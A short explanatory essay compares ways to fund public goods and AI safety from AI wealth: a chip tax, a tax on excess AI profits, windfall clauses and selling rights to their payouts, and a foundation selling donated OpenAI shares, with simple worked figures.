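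A tax on AI chips would raise money immediately, before AI companies make any profit. If buyers spent $500 billion a year on chips, a 2% tax would raise up to $10 billion a year. Ordinary customers would pay some of this through higher prices. A heavy tax would also slow AI development, which might make it safer but would delay its benefits. Companies could respond by building data centres in countries without the tax.

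A tax on unusually high AI profits would burden customers less, but it would raise nothing until the profits arrive. Investors would lose money sooner. If they expect the tax to take $100 of future profits, in today's money, the shares are worth $100 less now. Anyone who buys the shares later pays the lower price and avoids the loss. The tax therefore falls largely on today's shareholders, provided investors believe the government will collect it.

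A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Suppose a company promises a fifth of any yearly profits above 1% of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. If the company made $1 trillion in a year, it would owe nothing. If it made $2 trillion, it would owe $160 billion. The promise is easy to make because it costs the company little today, but the money arrives only after AI has succeeded.

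The company could raise money sooner by selling the right to a future payment. If investors thought there was a 5% chance of a single $160 billion payment in ten years, and wanted a 10% return, they would pay about $3.1 billion for it now. That may be more than donors will give to AI safety in 2026. But investors would pay that much only if they trusted the company to hand over such a large sum, so the promise would need to be a binding contract that also covered any successor company.

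A charity that is given shares doesn't have to wait for future wealth, because it can sell them at any time. The OpenAI Foundation, which may start funding AI safety in 2026, owns a large stake in OpenAI, which gains value as investors become more optimistic about the company. If the foundation sells shares, the money comes from people alive today who are betting on that future wealth.
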